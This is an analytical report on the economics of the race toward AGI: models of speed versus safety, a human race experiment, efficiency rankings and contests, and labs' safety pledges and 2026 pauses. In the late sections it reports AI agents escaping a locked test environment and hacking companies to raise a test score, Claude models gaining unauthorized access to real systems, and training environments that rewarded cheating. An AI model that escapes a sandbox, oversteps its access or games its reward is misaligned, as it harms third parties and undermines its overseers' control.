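*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI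 firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar result for the United States and China. Both would suffer in a catastrophe whichever side caused it, so that harm doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to go first.

This reasoning depends on the catastrophe being nearly as likely if one firm drops out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses removes some of the danger at least until its rival catches up, so it gains something from pausing. That seems reasonable with only two or three labs at the frontier, but one lab's pause would hardly matter if there were ten.

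Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can make its rivals slow down by committing to go slower itself, if they believe the commitment. In Gan's study, labs also slow down when a rival does, but not by enough to remove most of the danger. The two studies disagree more about resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more compute can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and safety. Limiting compute could therefore make the outcome less safe in an industry with few firms, even though it would delay AGI.

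### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated race to develop AI. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and faced one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

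A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

The game gives a large reward for a small lead. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum risk, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points.

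Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would be more careful with the higher maximum. In a third group, which the researchers added later, the maximum was 10% and players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble didn't predict their choices in the race.

The best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe was the competitor's last move. The odds were about twice as high if the competitor had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When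 a player had last chosen Unsafe, being further behind was associated with lower odds of choosing it again.

These patterns came from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking competition caused. And a player's setback hurt nobody else, whereas the danger in Gan's model comes largely from labs putting one another at risk. The experiment is better evidence that people match a rival's recklessness than that rivalry makes them reckless.

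Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game, as well as versions with three to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect, contrary to the theories that more labs make a race faster. But some models lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated their expected payoffs, so their choices are a poor test of those theories.

### Are labs in a race, or only racing?

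A lab's speed doesn't prove that speed is in its interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the situation to a room full of chess champions playing hard when all the prizes are for checkers. It also describes cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city needs more reason to want a horse than seeing its neighbor pull one in.

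Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to justify going fast at others' expense, and to argue that asking rivals to slow down is pointless. Both arguments hold only if the payoffs reward speed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, since countries could get most of the benefits by cooperating, at much lower risk.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models when the payoffs reward speed. In the model, teams that ignore safety advance faster but risk losing everything. If they advance 1.5 times as fast, ignoring safety is better for everyone when the risk is below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, teams tend to ignore safety even though they would all do better being careful. Above 78%, being careful is the better strategy. Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges follow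 the same pattern, although they come from a very different model.

The human experiment suggests that people may race even when the payoffs favor caution. Of the four simple strategies Fernández Domingos and Han compared, the best ones started with Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60%. When it was 90%, the only stable one started with Safe and then copied the competitor. Yet players in the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. The evidence isn't clear-cut, because a player could still gain from a single Unsafe move at 90%. The result is consistent with Han and colleagues' warning that belief in a race can do harm even if there isn't one.

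For AI labs, the answer depends partly on which reward we consider. Customers pay more for the best model, whether or not a lab could gain a decisive lead by automating research. Such a lead is much more speculative, but a lab that believes in it will act as if the prize were enormous. Its rivals will then face a faster competitor, even if they think it is mistaken.

### From speed to the size of a training run

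In these models, labs choose a speed, a level of precaution or a division of resources. None of the models includes a training run, so we need further assumptions to conclude that rivals make labs train larger models.

A larger run on the same chips delays a lab at first. Doubling a run like Astra's without adding chips would delay the lab by more than four months, which in Gan's baseline would lower its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 27%. The larger run would be worthwhile only if the better model later saved more time than the lab had lost. OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5.

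Large final runs must also be a good use of research compute. Gan's research share covers experiments as well as final runs, so a lab could double its research effort without making any single run larger. If AI systems begin to do most of the research, labs may want even more of their chips for inference, to run thousands of these systems at once. The race to automate AI research could then greatly increase total compute while final runs grow slowly.

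Finally, labs have to respond to rivals by buying more compute. In Gan's model they can't, because each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever its rivals do. Under the common rule, a lab's total compute would grow about 2,900-fold over 69 months, and the 0.06% it put into capability research would by then be about 1.7 times all the compute it had at the start. A racing lab would finish with about four times its starting compute in research. The common rule would make the period almost four times as long, but the slower labs would end it with nearly half as much research compute as the racing ones, enough for very large training runs.

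## Rewards for doing more with less compute

A lab has less reason to race for compute if it can earn money and respect with a smaller training run. Some customers already pay for models that are just good enough, and some rankings take cost into account. Researchers have proposed more such rewards, including rankings that divide scores by cost and contests with equal budgets. Most of these rewards favor cheaper models, which do not always take less compute to train.

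### The falling cost of a fixed score

Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for lucky guesses. Google's Flan-UL2 reached that level in early 2023 with about 10^23.1 FLOP. By March 2025, when their data ended, Nvidia's Minitron 4B had scored slightly higher with about 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Nvidia's own methods and progress shared across the field contributed about equally to the reduction. With smaller developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

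The 50-fold figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia cut down to make Minitron 4B. According to Nvidia, that model had 15 billion parameters, and the company trained what remained of it on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that step took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which matches Mertens and colleagues' figure. But Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2. The saving is therefore real only for a developer that already has the larger model.

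A score of 15% is also very low, since the best model in the same data scored 84.6%. The compute used by the top models was rising steeply while the cost of scoring 15% fell.

### Will small budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little money will end up with models nearly as good as the leaders'. They compare a leading lab with a developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, and better algorithms make that compute go 2.8 times as far. Both developers get these gains, but only the leader also raises its budget, by about 3.6 times a year. Loss depends on effective compute, C:

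L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

At the start, each developer has a reducible loss of 0.85. The small developer's effective compute then grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold, so after t years the difference in loss is:

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The table applies this formula. The last column uses another equation from the paper to calculate how much ordinary text an ideal judge would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts that text better.

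| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Tokens needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.17 | 16 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 79 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks because both models approach the same floor. By the tenth year, the leader spends $340 million for a smaller advantage than it got for $3,600 in the first. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern with other growth rates, but the peak comes after about ten years when they use Kaplan and colleagues' older scaling law.

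The weakest assumption is that better algorithms help both developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which has the same lead author, found that much of the progress appears only in large runs. If algorithms improved a $1,000 run only tenfold over ten years, the final gap would be about 0.34 instead of 0.09.

The real-world data are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were rapidly catching up with the best ones. But when they used parameter counts as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. Cheap models may be catching up because labs with large budgets are making them.

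The theory also covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, which modern labs rely on heavily and in which a model can learn skills that the text doesn't contain.

### Cheaper models near the top

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the firm's coding index, it did as well as two of Anthropic's best models for about half the price. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it scored 59 at an average of $6.86 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each scored 58, at $12.61 and $15.47.

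A low price doesn't prove that a model took little compute. Neon cost 17% less per task than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, while producing about 15% more tokens, so the entire saving came from a lower price per token. Google may have made the model more efficient to run or accepted a lower profit. The price also doesn't reveal the size of Neon's training run.

OpenAI sells a cheaper model beside its flagship. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, at about 15% of the cost per task. A customer satisfied with Astra in September could therefore have switched to Sol by November and paid about 85% less per task.

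Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, on December 1. It was cheap and did well on a public coding benchmark, but Amazon (2026) also published results from tasks it had kept out of the training data. All figures below are percentages of tasks completed.

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding benchmark) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
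| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | 21.3 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's private, very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Ergo scores about as well as a frontier model on the public coding benchmark, but it is 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on the private software tasks and much further behind on long ones. Small differences in accuracy at each step add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate that a large budget keeps its advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

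### Customers who need the best model

Ergo averaged $1.41 per task on Amazon's private software tasks, about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The article warns that retries and human review could reduce the saving. Suppose a customer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, each attempt has the same chance of success, and an engineer has to check every one. Then:

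cost of an accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

If checking is free, an accepted result costs $2.16 with Ergo and about $16.50 with Opus. The two cost the same when a check costs about $40, or 24 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Above that, Opus costs less per accepted result, even though its price is ten times higher. Ergo would do worse if it kept failing at the same difficult tasks, since retrying wouldn't help.

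Cheap models are more useful when their output can be checked automatically. A company that can run a program's tests in seconds can tolerate many failed attempts, while one that needs a lawyer to read every draft can't. Some customers, however, have to keep up with rivals. A security team may need the best model if attackers are using it, even if a cheaper one would have been good enough a year ago. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar exception for competitive settings, where a small difference in ability can decide who wins.

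Cheap models have not protected Google's reputation either. Between May and September 2026, the company released four of its fast, low-cost Flash models but not its promised flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that many industry insiders questioned whether Google could still catch up. Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" after a Meta model overtook all of Google's on the Intelligence Index. At the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's score, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) declared Google one of the top three labs again. Google regained that standing with a high score, although a launch discount also made Argon cheaper than Astra.

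An individual can win respect with very little compute. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde, an independent researcher, describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model solved 44% of a public set of visual puzzles, more than many large language models solve. He says an earlier version went viral and drew comments from well-known researchers. People were impressed because the run was so small. A frontier lab would gain less from the same result, since investors and customers expect it to have the best model overall.

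### "Green AI" and reporting compute

Most proposals for changing these rewards start with disclosure. In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues asked researchers to treat efficiency as a main measure of success, alongside accuracy. They described the cost of a result as proportional to three quantities:

cost ∝ E × D × H

"Green AI" treats the compute needed to produce an AI result as proportional to the product of three things: the compute needed to process one example, the amount of training data, and the number of experiments needed to find the right settings. It recommends that papers report floating-point operations (FLOP), because electricity use and running time also depend on the hardware.

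Including H matters a great deal for today's labs. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At that share, a lab that reports only its final runs leaves out about 90% of what it spent on R&D compute.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards require figures such as training time, model size and energy use, because developers have little incentive to provide them voluntarily. They thought leaderboards could enforce this better than conferences, since developers often submit a model to a leaderboard before publishing a paper. Users could then rank models by the qualities they care about, weighting each as they choose, or hide models above a certain size. A team that couldn't afford to train the most accurate model could compete on efficiency instead.

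NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has adopted a version of the idea. In its checklist, it asks authors how much compute each experiment used and whether the whole project needed more than the reported experiments. But Hao and colleagues surveyed authors and found that papers often understate the compute behind them. Frontier labs can also avoid the question because they don't need a conference to publish their models.

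Requiring labs to disclose their compute also doesn't ensure that people will admire them for using less. Labs once announced parameter counts to show how large their models were, and OpenAI still mentions the number of chips that trained Astra. Labs could likewise compete to report the highest compute figure.

### When dividing by cost reverses a ranking

A ranking can include cost by dividing each model's score by what it costs to run, as the last column does for these three models. Artificial Analysis published the scores and costs in late September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol's cost comes from *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

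| Model | Score | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | $3.26 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), with launch discount | 53 | $1.99 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 52 | $0.72 | 72 |

Sol has the lowest score but by far the most points per dollar. Argon beats Astra on points per dollar only because of Google's 50% launch discount. At the full price of $3.98, Argon would get 13 points per dollar and come last. A lab that can afford to charge less for a while can therefore improve its place in this kind of ranking.

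The ratio can also reward useless models. A program that guesses at random might score 1 point and cost a hundredth of a cent per task, which gives it 10,000 points per dollar, about 140 times Sol's ratio.

A minimum score solves this problem. If a model must score at least 50 to qualify, the guessing program is excluded, and the remaining model that uses the least compute wins. But the choice of minimum can change the winner, which is Sol at 50 or 52 and Argon at 53. If the organizers always set the minimum at the best score so far, labs have to match the leader before their efficiency counts.

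Artificial Analysis avoids choosing one minimum by showing which models are on the "Pareto frontier" of score and cost. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the table, Sol and the discounted Argon are on the frontier, and Astra is not, because Argon has the same score at a lower cost. The guessing program would also be on the frontier, but at the very bottom, so readers would not mistake it for the best model.

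Several labs can be on a frontier at once. In November, OpenAI's models made up most of it, and Anthropic's and Meta's made up the rest. Meta's Muse Ember scored far below the top of the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis advertised it as the cheapest model to score 36.

Labs now use such results in their marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes both models as doing better work with fewer tokens. That doesn't show that the rankings changed what OpenAI built, since its customers wanted lower bills anyway. But the rankings make price claims easier to check. Google said that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cost less than half as much as competing models, yet *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* points out that it cost more to run through Artificial Analysis' tests than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low price per token can still cost more to run if it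 uses many more tokens.

### How a cheap model can require a larger run

Cost per task includes inference but not training. A lab can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on more text. A model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 2.6 times as much text, according to the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. It would cost half as much to run but take 30% more compute to train. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 21 times as much text and five times as much training compute.

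A ranking by cost per task could therefore encourage larger training runs. It could also do so by rewarding models like Minitron, which are cheap because a lab trained a large model first. To reward smaller runs, a ranking would have to count training compute, including that of any larger model the small one was made from. Labs would have to disclose these figures, and someone would have to decide how to divide a large model's training compute among the smaller ones made from it.

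Customers pay only for the finished model, so it is reasonable that the ranking they find most useful leaves out training. But a ranking that included training would do more to slow the growth of training runs.

### Contests with a fixed budget

In a contest with a fixed budget, everyone has the same limit on some resource, and the best result wins. In the earlier example of two equally good labs competing for a prize, both paid for a larger run and remained tied. If the rules allow only the smaller run, neither can gain by spending more. They still compete on method, but a lab that falls behind can't respond with a larger run.

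Limiting resources in a contest rewards efficiency only if the limit covers what contestants would otherwise use more of. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits the text that a language model may learn from to 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by the age of 13, or 10 million in a smaller division. At first the organizers didn't limit how many times a model could go through the text, so contestants could use more compute by training on the same text repeatedly. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong relationship between training compute and performance among the entries. For 2025, the organizers limited most entries to ten passes through the text.

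The NanoGPT speedrun, started by the researcher Keller Jordan in 2024, rewards contestants for training a language model to a set quality as fast as possible. They train on eight Nvidia H100 chips until the model's loss on a fixed body of text falls to 3.28. The baseline took 45 minutes, and by 2025 contestants had cut that to under three. Because the hardware and the target loss are fixed, contestants compete on how efficiently they train. Jordan later joined OpenAI, which suggests that work on short training runs can advance a career.

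Even under these rules, a contestant with a large cluster can try thousands of variations and submit the best, so a strict limit on the final run may push contestants to compete on H, the number of experiments. Frontier labs already use most of their R&D compute on experiments. Organizers could limit experiments too, but they can't see what contestants run on their own computers.

EfficientQA, a question-answering contest held at NeurIPS in 2020, limited the size of the finished system. One division allowed systems of up to 6 gigabytes, and another allowed up to 500 megabytes. A third gave the prize to the smallest system that answered at least 25% of questions correctly.

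### ARC Prize

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI solves unfamiliar puzzles, uses both cost rankings and restricted contests. Its *Leaderboard* plots each model's score against its cost per task because the foundation considers efficiency part of intelligence. Expensive models can still appear on it and set records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a record score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000.

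Its contests have stricter rules. Entries must run offline, so contestants can't pay to use a frontier lab's model, and winners must publish their code. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus. Tufa Labs won the contest for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, with a score of 72.56%. That is higher than Astra's score, but the two are directly comparable only if they come from the same games.

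So progress doesn't have to be slow on a fixed budget, but the contestants still benefited from other people's training runs. The 2025 winners started from an open model with 4 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained on a vast amount of text, and the rules didn't count that compute. Contests like this are better evidence of how much people can do with an existing model than of how little compute AI needs in total.

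The $150,000 bonus is also far too small to affect a frontier lab, since it is about 0.01% of the estimated $1.25 billion cost of Astra's training run. A lab might enter for the prestige, but it could do that with a small side project and leave its main training run unchanged.

### Limits on the number of papers

Conferences can also limit how many entries each person submits. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, authors may still use AI, but the program committee limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions under their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

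Submissions have roughly doubled despite the limit per author. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. There might have been more without the limit, but it can't control the total when more people submit.

The rule removes the reward for a sixth paper, which could save some inference compute. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to train a smaller model, and an author with a lot of compute could still spend more of it on each of five papers. A conference that wanted to affect training runs would do better to offer a separate award for papers that stay under a compute limit, like the smaller divisions in BabyLM and EfficientQA.

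### Do labs reinvest the savings?

The main objection to rewarding efficiency is that labs will put whatever they save into larger runs. Economists call the general problem the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

Whether this happens depends on what a lab gains from a better model. Suppose a new method makes each FLOP ten times as effective, and nothing else changes, including the price of a FLOP. The table shows how much compute a lab should then buy to maximize the model's value minus its cost.

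| How the model's value depends on effective compute | Compute the lab buys after a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| The model only has to reach a fixed standard | One tenth as much |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same value | The same amount |
| Value grows with the square root of effective compute | Ten times as much |

In the first case, the lab keeps the whole saving. In the second, the new method gives the lab a better model for the same money, but another tenfold increase in compute is worth no more than before, so the lab doesn't change its budget. In the third, the method makes additional compute so much more useful that the lab buys a lot more of it.

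A company that processes invoices fits the first case once its model is good enough. The test scores that Mertens and colleagues report are closer to the second, because each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the log-odds. Sales may be closer to the third if each improvement opens up much more valuable work, as some investors in Anthropic seem to expect.

Competition makes reinvestment more likely. In the earlier example of two labs competing for a prize of 10, each will pay for a larger run if the extra cost is less than 5, so a step that costs 30 would end their race. But if both learn to get the same improvement with 7.5 times less compute, the step costs only 4 and both take it. That factor is Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the progress that developers shared over about two years. The labs end up tied, with better models but less money, and the race continues.

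The record of the past few years mostly supports the objectors. AI chips have improved so quickly since 2023 that the cost of a training run of fixed size would have fallen by about a third each year. Instead, labs have scaled up, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the best model's training compute grew about 600-fold, even with the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, while the compute needed to reach a low, fixed score fell 50-fold.

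These trends show that labs didn't keep the savings, but not that the savings caused the larger budgets, because revenue, investment and competition were also growing. Labs might have spent just as much on less efficient chips and ended up with worse models.

OpenAI's switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is a better test, because a specific improvement, better post-training, came just before the smaller GPT-5 run. So a lab can respond to greater efficiency by training a smaller model, at least for a while. But OpenAI's overall use of compute did not fall. Its R&D compute spending was still rising steeply that year, and Astra then became its largest run yet.

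The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest open to anyone with eight chips, is a smaller example. Jordan and his collaborators set records in it using Muon, a new way they developed to calculate adjustments to a model's parameters. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI then reported that Muon could match a standard method with about half the training compute. Moonshot used a modified version to make a very large run more productive, training the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

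Without Muon, Moonshot might have trained Kimi K2 with twice the compute, or it might have trained a smaller model, but nobody outside the company can tell which. Labs could help answer such questions by publishing the training budget they approved before an efficiency gain and the amount they eventually spent.

Customers also seem to spend their savings on more usage, since Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate implies that total customer spending hardly changes when prices fall. More usage takes more inference compute, but how much more depends on whether the price fell because the model became more efficient or because the lab accepted a smaller profit.

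Rewards for efficiency can still help people with little money, and they can let a lab that has decided to train smaller models keep some of its customers. But they are much less likely to persuade a lab to train smaller models while its rivals are free to spend what they save through efficiency on larger runs.

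## Pledges, pauses and rules that bind every lab

A lab can promise to slow down regardless of what its rivals do, or a government can require all labs to slow down together. Labs limited their own work several times in 2026, usually by stopping particular projects for a few weeks, but there is no public sign that any of them trained a smaller model as a result. No government has yet imposed a common limit, though fairly detailed proposals now exist.

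### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development on its own if necessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched levels of AI capability with safeguards against catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

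Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, drops that promise. The company's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one lab paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful labs "would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

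In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from the most capable state hackers.

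The new policy still provides for delays in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. And if all its close rivals can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

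Waiting would set Anthropic back relatively little in both situations, because either nobody is close behind or its rivals already have safeguards in place. Under the policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, when a pause would set it back the most. It kept the old policy while the safeguards were manageable, and rewrote the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have meant stopping.

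### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." The statement had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

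The signatories' only request is for the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They don't ask any lab to slow down now, and they propose no limit, deadline or penalty. They explain that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Signing required no sacrifice from the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, while SpaceXAI was absent.

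The statement is useful evidence that people inside the labs think they face something like the situation in the two-lab table at the start of this report, though employees may like to believe that rivals leave them no choice. The signatories agree much less about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that one of them, Joshua Achiam, didn't know what form the tools should take. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that pacing will remain politically confusing until somebody defines it.

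### What the labs stopped in 2026

The table lists the main interruptions that labs have disclosed or the press has reported. An RL environment is a practice task and the program that scores it.

| Month | Lab | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month |
| August | OpenAI | Some RL, including its largest RL run | Two weeks, by press accounts |
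| August | Anthropic | Its higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November | Anthropic | The start of its next pretraining run | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the April freeze. The company was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. In a separate security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Anthropic did this without any promise from its rivals, but it had selfish reasons too, since broken training tasks make worse models.

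OpenAI announced its pause on August 18. Three days later, *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company's largest RL run was still on hold while it studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment," meaning its models didn't reliably pursue the goals it intended. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) puts the pause at two weeks. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the pause, but its expanded monitoring used extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

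Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run, in September.

Anthropic didn't appear to follow. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said it wouldn't need to pause if it kept to its own safeguards. But on August 31, it disclosed that it had stopped its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Most of its RL had resumed by then.

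The two labs slowed down at about the same time, but each had suffered its own accidents, so this is weak evidence that one lab's restraint leads to another's. Anthropic also disclosed its pause too late for OpenAI to pause in response. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. OpenAI had already paid to train it, so shelving it saved no training compute. The company also lost whatever the model would have earned before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. Google kept releasing models, with four in the seven weeks to November 18 by Artificial Analysis' count.

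### The six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that labs now need to slow down. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei confirms that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He says no incident prompted the decision. He considers six weeks a very substantial delay because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

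Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to other projects, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Its contracts require it to pay for its chips during the delay, but it can use them to run experiments or serve customers.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group whose figures Gan used), thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

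In Gan's baseline, a lab that falls a month behind loses 2.75% of what it stands to gain. If Anthropic's stake is its $1.5 trillion valuation, falling a full six weeks behind would cost it about $57 billion, while falling two or three days behind would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. The second loss is still large, but far easier for a company to accept.

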